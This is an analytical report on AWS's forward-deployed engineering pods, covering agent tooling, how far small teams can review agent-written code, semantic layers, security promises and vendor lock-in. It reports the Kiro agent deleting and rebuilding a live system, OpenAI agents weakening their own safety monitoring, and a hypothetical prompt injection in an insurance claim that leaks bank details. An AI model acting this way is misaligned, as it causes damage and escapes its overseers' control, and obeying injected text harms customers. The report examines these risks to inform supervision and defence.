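AWS names Kiro, Strands and Bedrock AgentCore as the tools behind the Delivery Agent. It has also tied one product, AWS Context, directly to FDE work. Mitchell discussed AWS Context with Constellation Research at the launch, along with semantic layers, software that records what a company's data mean. He expected to set up this kind of context in "probably almost all" engagements. AWS Transform belongs to a different programme. Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026*, reports that AWS has built it into its scheme for partners who move customers' systems to the cloud.

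| Tool | What it does | Where AWS has placed it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Context | Gives agents a shared understanding of a company's data | FDE engagements |
| Kiro | Coding tool in which AI works from written specifications | AWS Professional Services; Amazon's own teams |
| Strands Agents | Framework for programming agents | AWS Professional Services |
| Bedrock AgentCore | Runs agents, and the connectors they use, in the cloud | AWS Professional Services |
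| AWS Transform | Helps to modernise and move older systems | Partners' migration projects |
| AWS Security Agent | Attacks a system to find its weaknesses | General sale |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Helps to operate running systems | General sale |

The Security Agent and the DevOps Agent would be useful to a pod because they cover work that its six engineers have little time for, and AWS says they can run for hours or days without constant human oversight. But AWS hasn't linked them to the FDE unit. At its annual conference in December 2026, AWS also promoted products called Ergo and Greenlight. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, interprets these two products and Context as a bid to govern companies' agents as well as supply the computing.

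AWS has not disclosed how many agents each FDE engineer supervises, how much of the code in customers' systems the agents write, or which models the pods use. Its guide to version 2.4 lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these are only the defaults in a free tool, and anyone can change them by editing a line. AWS lets customers choose the models for the Delivery Agent, so pods may use different models for different customers. AWS also hasn't said what the pod approves and what the customer approves. In the claims example, that would determine whether the claims manager saw requirement 11.

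### How one project could speed up the next

Amazon says that each customer project "compounds intelligence for their next". Read literally, this means the same customer's next project, and it's easy to believe. For example, a pod that moves from claims intake to payments already has a connector to the claims database, a set of steering files, and a rule about accident dates. The team also doesn't have to answer the same questions again, and AWS Labs added a way to reuse recorded answers to the workflow in version 2.7.0.

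More ambitiously, AWS claims that its Delivery Agent gets "sharper with every project" because consultants feed what they learn from different customers back into it. Partners are supposed to do something similar with their reusable delivery harness. Chen told Haranas that AWS expects every partner-led engagement to build up a harness that the partner owns permanently, and that AWS wants to see the harness before it grants its new credential, the FDE Competency.

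Chen's list of what goes into the harness includes domain ontologies, which set out an industry's concepts and how they relate, and evaluation frameworks for testing an agent's answers. It also includes tools for operating agents, context graphs that link the information an agent needs, and MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way for agents to use outside tools and data. An MCP server is in effect a reusable connector, and AWS lets customers run their own on AgentCore. Partners should also build agents for their own use, such as one that proposes design decisions while the team works.

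Suppose a pod moves to a second insurer. If both companies bought their claims software from the same supplier, the connector's code should work with new passwords and some changed settings. The ontology can record that a claim belongs to a policy and that cover depends on the date of the accident, since any insurer knows that. The driver from March is a made-up test case, so the pod can reuse it. But a connector to a database the first insurer built for itself would be no use to anyone else.

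The 400 real reports have to stay with the insurer, and so do any test cases or prompts that quote them. Amazon promises that customer data "never leaves the customer's governance framework", which should cover this. It is less clear whether the promise covers what the pod has learned. Suppose one of the saved rules sends every claim above £2,000 to a human handler. The rule contains no personal data, but a rival who saw it would know exactly how much the insurer's agent can pay out unchecked.

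Version 2.4 of the workflow partly solves this by letting a team keep its learned rules in separate "spaces". A pod could give each customer its own space and start the next one from AWS's general defaults. This protects the first insurer, but nothing the pod learned there helps the second until somebody copies it across. An engineer would have to go through the rules one at a time and decide which are general knowledge about insurance and which are the customer's secrets. AWS hasn't published a procedure for this or said whether a customer gets to see the list of rules.

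## How well can five or six people supervise the agents?

A pod of five or six engineers can approve the important decisions and check the riskiest code, but it almost certainly can't read everything its agents write. How much that matters depends on what AWS means by supervision. Amazon promises that engineers will "verify and guide" the agents, which could mean approving each step, reviewing finished work, or monitoring a running system.

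### Approving, reviewing and monitoring

Engineers approve a plan before the agent acts on it. At the invented insurer, an engineer rejected the plan to write claims straight into the database, so nobody had to find that problem in the code later. An engineer can approve a plan quickly because it is much shorter than a program, but the plan shows only what the agent intends to do.

In review, an engineer reads the finished code and the test results before the release. This can catch code that doesn't match the plan, but it takes far more reading.

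Once the customer agent is handling real claims, somebody monitors its decisions and steps in when they go wrong. A mistake may already have cost money by then, but monitoring can catch problems that didn't exist at launch, such as the renamed field on the insurer's web form.

AWS describes approval in the most detail, through the gates in AI-DLC. Its job advertisements ask engineers to review code, but AWS hasn't said whether a person reads every line that a pod releases, or whether code that moves money gets a second reader. The AI-DLC agent that monitors logs should detect a crashed server, but it might not detect a customer agent that runs without errors but pays the wrong people. AWS hasn't said who would check for that or how often.

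CIO Dive describes the projects as having "humans in the loop", which could mean any of these jobs. Haranas reports that AWS tests its partners' engineers on human control, so AWS presumably has a standard, but the launch announcement doesn't include one.

### More code than anyone can read

Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and somebody normally has to review it before it is accepted. Agents opened over 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March.

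AWS hasn't published figures for its pods, but an experiment at OpenAI gives a rough idea. According to the newsletter AI Fire, a team there built a real product without writing any code by hand. In five months the agents generated about a million lines, and the team merged 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Over about 108 working days, that implies an average of four engineers, close to the size of a pod.

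A million lines divided by 1,500 pull requests is about 667 lines each, so each engineer's agents produced about 2,333 lines a day. If an engineer can carefully review 300 lines an hour and has three hours a day for it, with the rest spent on plans, meetings and the agents' questions, they can read 900 lines, or 39% of the total. That percentage depends heavily on the reading speed, which is a guess.

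| Assumed review speed | Time to read one day's code | Share read in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 15.6 hours | 19% |
| 300 lines an hour | 7.8 hours | 39% |
| 500 lines an hour | 4.7 hours | 64% |

At the middle speed, a pod of six would produce 14,000 lines a day and read 5,400. It would leave about 275,000 lines unread over the 32 or so working days in a 45-day engagement.

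That estimate may be too pessimistic. Some of those lines would be tests and settings, which need less attention. OpenAI's team was building a new product, whereas a pod that connects existing systems may need much less code. But if two people have to read every line, the pod's coverage falls from 39% to 19%. OpenAI's team also used GPT-5, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

A sensible pod would read selectively. If a fifth of the code handles money, personal data or permissions, each engineer would have about 467 lines of it to review per day, which would take just over three hours even at the slowest speed in the table. So six engineers could probably review the dangerous code properly if they can identify it, but the insurer's rule about active policies didn't look dangerous to the engineer.

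### What happened to review at other companies

Software companies seem to hit this limit. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which coding agents significantly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software the firms shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article on the same study, reports that requests for review nearly doubled and review times rose by 49%, which cancelled out the time saved in writing code.

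Reviewers' work probably grew by less than the threefold increase you get by multiplying those two figures, because review times may include the days a change spends waiting for somebody to open it. A pod can avoid some of that waiting because its engineers all work on one project, but it still has to queue for the customer's security team.

Reviewers may also become less careful, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Suppose one change in 50 contains a serious mistake. An engineer who reviews 3.5 changes a day will see one roughly every three working weeks and approve 49 good changes in between. Most people would find it hard to read the fiftieth change as closely as the first.

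In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for this effect among 669 developers in 103 repositories, using 11 measures of their behaviour before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as the theory predicts. Awan then compared these changes with those among 228 developers whose repositories had no agent activity. Subtracting the control group's changes, a method called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect everybody. Reviews in the control group had changed in much the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. The only large effect that remained was a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions. Testing also improved a little.

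This is decent evidence against the simplest explanation, that people get lazy once agents arrive, but it isn't conclusive. Developers in the control group could have used AI in their own editors without leaving a trace in the repository, so AI might still explain part of the general trend. The agents may have written the longer descriptions themselves. Awan measured how people reviewed, not how many mistakes they missed. A pod should worry about permissive reviews whatever caused them.

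Awan's faster reviews also seem to conflict with the 49% increase at the 700 firms. This may be because reviewers with long queues start late and then read quickly. Neither study tested the kind of agents a pod uses on a customer's live systems.

### How much the leading AI developers still rely on people

Companies that build the best models also have a lot of practice using them, so their experience is a fair guide to how much supervision agents still need. AI generates 75% of Google's new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25% in October 2024.

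Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the laboratory's AI research from start to finish. "Steer" could mean anything from one correcting sentence to a day's work, and the other 12% of changes may still have had a reviewer. If the same rate applied to the 21 changes that a pod of six might make each day, 18 or 19 would need a person's help. A pod might well need to help more often, because it works on systems that are new to it.

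Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. He calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts can be right, since an agent can save a researcher hours and still need directions.

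OpenAI's measurements of its own agents, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), show how uneven these abilities are. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference. Rebuilding Bedrock's inference engine involves that kind of coding, so the six Amazon engineers who did it with agents probably did much more than approve the agents' work. Because results vary this much by task, a pod can't judge an agent's reliability on one kind of task from its record on another.

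Ordinary developers appear to hold a similar view. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that agents are among the top tools for writing and testing code, but what reaches production still depends on manual checks.

### The Kiro incident

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent, resolve a problem without intervening. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro's solution was to delete the system and rebuild it, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

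The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, described a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that AWS's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. In both incidents, the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon disputed much of this. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted AWS about it. The company had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

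Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In its earlier reply to the newspaper, Amazon denied only that the second incident had affected a "customer facing AWS service". Perhaps something went wrong internally that Amazon doesn't count as affecting AWS.

The two accounts of the December interruption are easier to reconcile. The permissions were too broad, as Amazon says, and an agent used them to do something drastic, as the newspaper's sources say. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but might well have asked a colleague first. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has a commercial interest, makes the same point: "Kiro had no colleagues." Calling the cause "user error" doesn't rule out a failure of supervision, because deciding what an agent may do is part of supervising it.

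AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon later answered another Financial Times report, this time about outages on its shopping website. In that reply, which Quinn (2026) dates to 11 March in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The February peer review rule may not conflict with this denial, since it could apply to everyone who touches a production system at AWS, with or without AI.

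The March statement also includes a small example of over-reliance, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says no AI-written code was involved in any of the website outages, so reviewing the agent's code would not have helped. Pods face the same risk whenever their agents read a customer's old manuals.

### Limits that work when nobody is watching

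A pod can rely less on human attention by limiting what the agents can do, starting with narrow permissions. The insurer's intake agent needs to look up policies and submit claims, but it never needs to delete a table. If its role doesn't include deletion, the database will reject the command regardless of the agent's reasoning. But somebody has to work out exactly what each agent needs, and an engineer on a 45-day schedule will be tempted to grant every permission and remove the unneeded ones later.

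Delivery agents can do most of their work in an isolated test environment, a copy of the system with made-up customers and no connection to the bank. If an agent deletes the database there, the team loses an hour. Amazon also promises "hardware-based isolation", which presumably keeps one AWS customer's data separate from another's. It wouldn't stop an agent with excessive permissions from deleting the insurer's own records.

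Automated tests check every change within minutes, and they check the fiftieth as thoroughly as the first. But the delivery agent's own tests would have missed the driver from March, so the claims manager should supply some of the test cases, and the delivery agents shouldn't have permission to change those cases.

Logs record what an agent read, what it decided and which commands it ran, so an engineer can reconstruct a failure. The agent must not be able to edit the logs or switch off the alarms. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misread routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

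If a release goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version, but this is much better at fixing code than recovering money. Suppose the insurer's payments agent can settle claims of up to £2,000 without approval, handles 15 an hour, and runs with a fault for six hours before anybody notices. It could pay out as much as £180,000 (2,000 × 15 × 6) in error. Restoring the old code would take minutes, but the insurer would have to ask up to 90 people to return the money. A cap of £30,000 a day on unapproved payments would limit the loss to that amount each day, even if nobody noticed the fault. The pod could also send only 5% of claims to the new version at first.

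The insurer can't tell from any of this whether an individual decision is right, because an agent can stay within its permissions, pass its tests and keep thorough logs while rejecting valid claims.

### Who watches the agents after the pod leaves?

By default, the customer supervises the customer agents. They run in its own AWS account, and Amazon expects "trained internal champions" to operate them. The launch announcement doesn't mention a period when AWS supervises them, so a customer that wants one should probably ask for it.

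A claims agent that works around the clock runs for 168 hours a week, so monitoring it constantly takes more than four full-time people. If the insurer has two trained engineers, the agent will run without either of them most of the time, even before counting holidays.

Checking a random sample of the agent's decisions finds mistakes, but slowly. The intake agent in the earlier example made 2 mistakes in 400 reports, an error rate of 0.5%. If an engineer checks *n* reports at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Checking 20 reports gives a chance of about 10%, and reaching 95% takes 598 reports, or six working weeks at 20 a day. If a change to the web form then quadrupled the error rate to 2%, the engineer would need to check 149 reports, over about eight working days, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one mistake wouldn't prove that the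 error rate had changed.

Automatic alarms are faster. The insurer can set them on the average payment, the share of claims the agent passes to staff, and the number of customers who complain. Any delivery agents that remain could also check the customer agents' decisions, although two agents built on the same model may well miss the same errors. A person still has to be responsible for the alarms and have the authority to switch the agent off at any hour.

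It is harder to settle who is responsible for a failure. GeekWire noted that the Kiro dispute raised the question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent's action goes wrong, even though it involved only one company. Suppose the pod sets up the payments agent's permissions in week four and leaves in week seven. In month five, one of the insurer's engineers approves a repair that a delivery agent proposed, and the payments agent then pays 60 claims twice. AWS could blame the insurer for approving the repair, while the insurer could blame the pod for not building in a daily cap.

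The insurer will have to deal with its policyholders either way. Whether it can recover any money from AWS depends on their contract, and Amazon's announcement doesn't discuss liability. Amazon might argue as it did about the Kiro incident, where it treated excessive permissions as a mistake by the people who granted them. In a pod's project, some of those people would work for AWS. The insurer would do well to settle the question of liability before launch, while its head of information security can still refuse to approve the release.

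## What stays with the customer when the engineers leave?

The customer keeps the running system, the documents that explain it, and a few employees who know how to operate it. That may well be enough for the customer to manage without the pod, but leaving AWS would be much harder because most of what the pod leaves behind runs on AWS's services.

By Amazon's account, each customer finishes with:

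- the deployed systems, running in the customer's own AWS account
- a knowledge graph, which is a structured map of the company's entities, rules and relations that agents can query
- runbooks for those systems
- documents that describe the architecture
- "trained internal champions", employees who can run the systems by themselves

The invented insurer would need the runbook when its payments system goes down, and the architecture documents perhaps a year later, when it replaces its claims database and has to find out what depends on the old one. By then the documents may be out of date and the champions may have resigned. Amazon's solution is to put as much of the expertise as possible into the knowledge graph, where it can't "rotate off" to another job. Forrester goes further and describes the engineers' real product as "an encoded answer to how this company decides things".

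### Two meanings of "active customer"

Suppose the insurer's finance department counts customers as active if they hold a policy today, while marketing counts anyone who has logged in to the website in the past year.

| Customer | Holds a policy | Logged in | Finance's view | Marketing's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Active | Not active |
| Ben | No | Yes | Not active | Active |
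| Carla | Yes | Yes | Active | Active |

Both departments report two active customers, so comparing the totals won't reveal the problem. Then the head of claims asks an agent to tell all active customers about a new number for reporting accidents. If the agent uses marketing's table, it writes to Ben, who has no policy, and misses Ana, who will call the old number after a crash.

A strong model might guess correctly here, since only policyholders need the number. It would have much less context if somebody asked only for a list of active customers. A semantic layer, software that records what a company's data means, would store "current policyholder" and "recent website user" as separate terms, each with a definition and a table. The agent could then pick the right term or ask which one the person meant.

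### How the semantic layer works

Amazon outlines the process in two sentences. *Build a semantic ontology to power AI assistants on AWS*, a guide on AWS's database blog, describes a similar process in much more detail, though a pod may not follow it exactly.

The first step is to connect the data sources. Software reads the name and type of every table and column and arranges them in a hierarchy, from the whole company down to single columns. An agent can then go from customer data to customer accounts to the right table without searching ten thousand columns.

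The second step enriches the descriptions. One column might contain codes such as "CANC" and "PEND", and another might contain the words "Cancelled" and "Pending". The software counts the different values in each column and takes samples, and a language model judges whether the second column explains the first. AWS says this typically finds 200 to 300 relationships per 1,000 columns.

The model also proposes a business term for each column, and the software checks whether an equivalent term already exists. The software turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Descriptions with similar meanings score close to 1. If the score is above a threshold, typically 0.85, the model checks whether the two terms are equivalent, and the software links equivalent columns to one term.

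Merging terms is useful when three tables have three names for the same sales region. It's risky for "active customer", because finance and marketing might describe their columns in nearly the same words, and the model could merge two terms that the departments need to keep separate. A person should check these merges, at least for terms that affect payments.

Next, the software publishes the result as a governed, versioned knowledge graph. "Governed" should mean that named people approve the definitions and decide who can see what. "Versioned" means that old definitions remain available. If finance decides in March to count policies in a 30-day grace period as active, the insurer can still reproduce February's figure with February's definition.

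Finally, agents query the graph. They can search by meaning, so a question about "customer churn" finds a column called "cancellation_rate". They retrieve only the definitions they need, then look up the live records. AWS argues that giving a model every table description at once makes its answers worse, even if the descriptions all fit in its memory.

### What is an ontology?

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. The insurer's ontology might include the rules that a policy covers a vehicle for a period and that every claim belongs to one policy. The knowledge graph can add particular facts, for example that policy 4471 covers Ana's car until June.

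The terms "semantic layer" and "ontology" have different histories, though people often use them loosely. *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers* (Talisman, 2026) traces semantic layers to dashboard software such as Looker, which let analysts define a metric once for everyone. Formal ontologies developed in fields like the life sciences, where software uses them to reason about the subject.

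The ontology in AWS's guide is closer to the dashboard tradition, since it consists mainly of tables, columns and business terms. AWS builds it from the existing databases because workshops with experts can take months or years. It expects automation to do "the foundational 80%" and experts to supply the rest in conversation with a model. This approach is sensible for a 45-day project, but the resulting ontology describes the insurer's databases better than its business. For example, the claims manager in the intake example had to supply the rule that cover depends on the date of the accident, which may not appear in any column. The 20% left to experts probably includes much of the information a claims agent most needs.

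A formal ontology can also catch bad data. AWS's *Model-driven graphs using OWL in Amazon Neptune* shows how to write one in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a public standard, and use it to validate a graph's entries. The insurer could use the same approach to flag a claim that doesn't belong to any policy.

### AWS Context and the Context Ontology Accelerator

AWS Context automates much of this process. AWS announced the product as "coming soon" in June 2026, in *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale*. *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that it was generally available by 3 December. Creating and storing a context graph is free for data in several AWS databases. Several features are still in preview. They let a company bring its own ontology, connect the graph to data catalogues from the data companies Snowflake and Databricks,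 and trace where data came from across more of its systems.

The service infers how a company's data fit together, and employees called data stewards review the results before agents rely on them. Agents query the graph through the Model Context Protocol, so they don't have to run on AWS's agent software. The service also tracks which sources agents use and which give correct results, and ranks the sources accordingly. AWS says that when one agent finds the right way to combine two tables, the others learn it without a person editing the graph.

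This saves work, but it could undermine the governance. If marketing's agents query active customers a hundred times a day and finance's agents do so twice, a ranking based on usage would favour marketing's table. Stewards can attach rules to the data, and the insurer should use those rules for any definition that matters.

Two early users told AWS that their agents became more accurate. The Spanish bank BBVA tested the service on questions about loan applicants' risk of default. Its agents answered 54% correctly with only raw data. Lagonsin reports that this rose to 89% with AWS Context and to as much as 97% after corrections. The manufacturer 3M said accuracy on its "top questions" doubled.

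BBVA's jump from 54% to 89% is large, and it makes sense that an agent does better once it knows the bank's rules. But neither company gave the number of questions, and an agent with only raw data is an easy baseline to beat. An engineer could have written the main rules into the agent's instructions, as many companies do now. The 97% is also hard to interpret, because the bank may have retested the agent on questions whose answers it had already corrected.

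Amazon's internal results are even less informative. In one test, agents found the right dashboard 40% more often, which could mean an increase from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 14%. *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent* (Shimmin, 2026) cites a 29-point gain in retrieval accuracy that Amazon reported and Shimmin's firm, Futurum, had not verified. The two figures almost certainly come from different tests, since together they would imply a rise from about 72% to about 101%.

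The Context Ontology Accelerator, which AWS had introduced by August 2026, deals with disputes that software can't settle. In Shimmin's example, sales and accounting may define "Net Revenue" differently. AI proposes definitions and relationships and points out contradictions, which the company's experts must resolve before the result goes into production. AWS labels the accelerator open source in a slide presentation, *Context Ontology Accelerator* (2026), so customers may be able to run and adapt it themselves.

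It isn't clear how much pods have used either tool. According to Constellation Research, Mitchell planned to add this kind of context to almost all engagements, but to include an ontology only "where it makes sense". AWS Context didn't go on general sale until about five months after the FDE unit launched, so the first pods must have used an early version or built the layer some other way. AWS hasn't publicly linked the accelerator to FDE projects, though it would suit them.

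Now that AWS Context is on sale, a customer can switch it on without a pod. The pod is still useful for getting finance and marketing to agree on what their terms mean, which may take longer than connecting the databases.

### What the security promises cover

Amazon makes three promises about security, but it doesn't describe the technical methods behind them.

| Promise | What it should prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
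|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based isolation | Another customer's software reading the insurer's data on a shared machine | The insurer's own agent reading or deleting too much |
| End-to-end encryption | A thief reading stolen disks or intercepted messages | Misuse by people or software with permission to decrypt the data |
| Data stays within the customer's governance framework | Data going to people or systems that the insurer's rules exclude | Harm that the insurer's rules allow |

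"End-to-end encryption" normally means only the sender and the recipient can read a message. An agent has to read a claim to assess it, so the claim can't stay encrypted while the agent works on it. Amazon probably means it encrypts data in storage and as it moves between systems.

A "governance framework" is a set of rules, so if those rules permit a model in another country to process claims, the data can go there without breaking Amazon's promise. An insurer that needs its data to stay in one country should put that in the contract.

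AWS Context adds a more specific control by giving each query the permissions of the person the agent works for, so a claims handler's agent can't open the payroll records if the handler can't. But the intake agent may process emails overnight without acting for any particular employee, so somebody has to give it its own permissions. The Kiro incident showed how much damage an agent can do when its permissions are too broad.

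None of the three promises would stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A fraudster could submit a claim with hidden instructions for the intake agent to include other customers' bank details in its reply. The agent could follow them while running on isolated hardware and reading data it is allowed to decrypt. The insurer's best protection is to keep bank details out of the agent's reach or block the agent from sending them.

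The customer can also trace each answer from AWS Context to its source. AWS's example is a claims agent that cites the exact policy clause behind a decision on water damage. An auditor can check such a decision quickly, though an agent can cite the wrong clause.

The pod's engineers also need access to the insurer's systems, at least while they build. The insurer should remove that access the day they leave and change any passwords they knew.

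### Independent of the pod, or of AWS?

AWS has a good case that customers can become independent of the pod. The customer's engineers help build the system before they take it over, and the code, runbooks and definitions stay in the customer's account. Documents alone rarely make a team self-sufficient, so the engineers' practice on the real system is probably the most valuable thing they keep. A fair test would be whether, six months later, the insurer's engineers can repair a broken connector, change a definition and build a second agent without calling AWS. At the launch, Amazon named no customer that had reached this stage.

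The customer may still depend on AWS after the engineers leave. Forrester argues that the cost of moving rises as data, workflows and institutional knowledge accumulate on a vendor's platform. It also says that platform providers, including AWS, increasingly use FDE teams to embed their products more deeply in customers' operations. Even if a pod did excellent work, the insurer would find AWS harder to leave because it would have more agents that depend on the platform.

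AWS's reply is that the customer owns the account and can take its knowledge elsewhere. AWS Context publishes its key metadata in Apache Iceberg, an open format for large data tables that other companies' software can read. Shimmin thinks this "explicitly neutralizes" the objection, and advises companies to demand the same from every vendor. (Futurum does paid work for many technology companies.)

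Shimmin is right that an open format is far better than a closed one, but it removes only part of the difficulty of switching away from AWS. Iceberg stores tables but doesn't search the graph, enforce permissions or run agents. AWS also promises to export "key" metadata, which may not include the rankings the service learned from agents' behaviour.

| What the insurer has | Could it move to another provider? |
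|---|---|
| Business definitions and other key metadata | Yes, through the Iceberg tables |
| An ontology written in OWL | Yes, to any graph database that supports OWL |
| Runbooks and architecture documents | Yes, but the steps that involve AWS services need rewriting |
| Agents' prompts and test cases | Mostly, though a different model would need fresh testing |
| Agents' code and connectors | Partly, since code that calls AWS services needs replacing |
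| Access permissions | No, the insurer must recreate them in the new provider's system |
| AWS Context's search and AgentCore, which runs the agents | No, the insurer must find substitutes |

The trained employees could move as well, but they would have to learn new tools. A data export is a small part of a move, as an invented example shows. Suppose the insurer has 12 agents after three years. Exporting the definitions might take an afternoon. If rewriting and testing each agent takes one engineer three weeks, the insurer's two trained engineers would need 18 weeks, and somebody else would have to look after the old system in the meantime.

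A company that already keeps everything on AWS has presumably accepted its dependence on AWS, and the pod adds to that dependence. The decision is harder for a company that uses several clouds. It could ask the pod to keep the business rules separate from the code that calls AWS. This would make the system easier to move later but would use up some of the 45 days.

Control of the account also doesn't determine who owns the work. Amazon refers to "the customer's code" but doesn't discuss copyright or the right to reuse it. This is a bigger problem when an AWS partner does the job, because Haranas reports that the partner keeps its reusable harness, including any domain ontologies. If the partner's engineers learn the insurer's claims rules and write them into an ontology, both companies might reasonably think they own it. The contract should specify which parts the partner can reuse for other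 clients.

### An exit, or another project?

Constellation Research reported at the launch that Mitchell promised an exit strategy and that AWS expects its engineers to stay for further use cases. These are compatible, because the insurer could run its claims agent alone and still invite the pod back to work on pricing.

AWS earns money from a customer's computing and storage whether or not the pod stays, and it can send engineers who are no longer needed to another customer. So it has a good reason to make customers independent of its engineers, but no commercial reason to help them leave its cloud. If the handover works, the insurer should need fewer AWS engineers for its second project than for its first. If the insurer needs a full pod for each project, it has probably bought systems without learning to build them.

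Forrester compares forward-deployed engineers to training wheels, which help immediately but only make sense if someone eventually takes them off. It considers temporary teams the right answer today, when almost no company can staff this work itself, but expects companies to replace them with permanent teams of their own employees. It advises customers to compare the number of the provider's engineers in the building two years from now with the number of their own.

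Forrester's main example is Uber, which placed 30 of its most AI-proficient engineers in its finance, legal and human resources departments for two weeks at a time. Over two months, 16 of these teams studied how people did the work and automated parts of it. One kind of financial report took 10 minutes instead of two days, and allocating capital across 150 cities took 30 minutes instead of 15 hours. These figures measure speed, so we can't tell from them whether the reports or allocations improved.

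Uber, a technology company, could spare 30 such engineers. The insurer has two, so it would have to hire more before it could do the same, competing for them with AWS, Microsoft, Google and every other company recruiting forward-deployed engineers.

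## What have the Allen Institute and the other first customers received?

Of the six customers Amazon named at the launch, only the National Football League (NFL) has said what it got from AWS FDE. It credits the unit with two products for football fans, both released months before the unit existed. The Allen Institute, Cox Automotive and Southwest Airlines have worked with AWS on publicly described projects, but nobody has credited those projects to AWS FDE. AWS named the National Basketball Association and Ricoh, a Japanese maker of office equipment, as customers without giving any details.

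### The Allen Institute

Amazon almost certainly means the Seattle nonprofit that studies the brain, cells and the immune system, which calls itself simply the Allen Institute. AWS also lists one of its divisions, the Allen Institute for Brain Science, among its customers. The name could also refer to the Allen Institute for AI, usually called Ai2, a separate Seattle organisation that builds AI models. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, helped found both.

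AWS had recently finished a large job at the Allen Institute. In November 2025 the institute launched the Brain Knowledge Platform, a database and research tool with data from over 34 million brain cells. AWS built the core computing infrastructure, and Google helped develop the AI models. Laboratories study different species with different methods and label the same types of cell differently, which makes their data hard to combine. The problem is much like the insurer's two meanings of "active customer". The platform puts their data into one vocabulary, so a researcher who studies a cell involved in Parkinson's disease can see how it behaves in healthy brains and in people with Alzheimer's.

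The platform launched more than seven months before AWS announced the unit, and the institute credits AWS in general, so a pod may not have done this work, although it resembles the work pods do.

In February 2026 the Allen Institute announced a project with Anthropic to build four kinds of agent. The agents would describe and categorise brain data, look for patterns across several types of data, design DNA, and classify brain cells by features such as shape and function. The institute hoped to cut months of work to hours but had no results to report yet, and it didn't give AWS any part in the project.

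Mitchell told Constellation Research at the launch that AWS had deployed FDEs at the Allen Institute, but he didn't say what they were building.

### Cox Automotive

Cox Automotive, which owns the car-shopping sites Autotrader and Kelley Blue Book, has the most impressive numbers of the six. According to AWS's *How Cox Automotive launched AI agents at scale using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the company considered 57 ideas for agents and put 17 into production in under a year. One of them, FleetMate, helps staff estimate the cost of repairs to commercial vehicles. A complex estimate used to take 8 to 48 hours and now takes 30 minutes. FleetMate's first version took four days to build.

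FleetMate produces an estimate in 30 minutes, which is 16 to 96 times faster than the previous 8 to 48 hours, although most of a 48-hour wait was probably time in a queue. AWS doesn't report how often FleetMate's estimates are right. AWS's other figures for Cox are weaker evidence. Consumers replied to an agent's messages more than three times as often, but that was in a small pilot, and the saving of 17,000 working hours is a projection.

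AWS credits these results to AgentCore, the service that runs the agents, and doesn't mention forward-deployed engineers. Cox Automotive says it took four days to build an agent system that cut a process from two days to under 30 minutes. The system is presumably FleetMate, which Cox presents as its own work.

AWS engineers did help Cox with other agents. Kell (2025), in *Amazon’s AWS launched a gen AI innovation lab for customers*, describes Cox as a client of the Generative AI Innovation Center. In the summer of 2025, about 100 employees of the two companies split into six teams at Cox's office, and by December all six of their concepts were in pilots with Cox's customers. Kell reports 20 ideas in production and AWS reports 17, possibly because they counted at different times.

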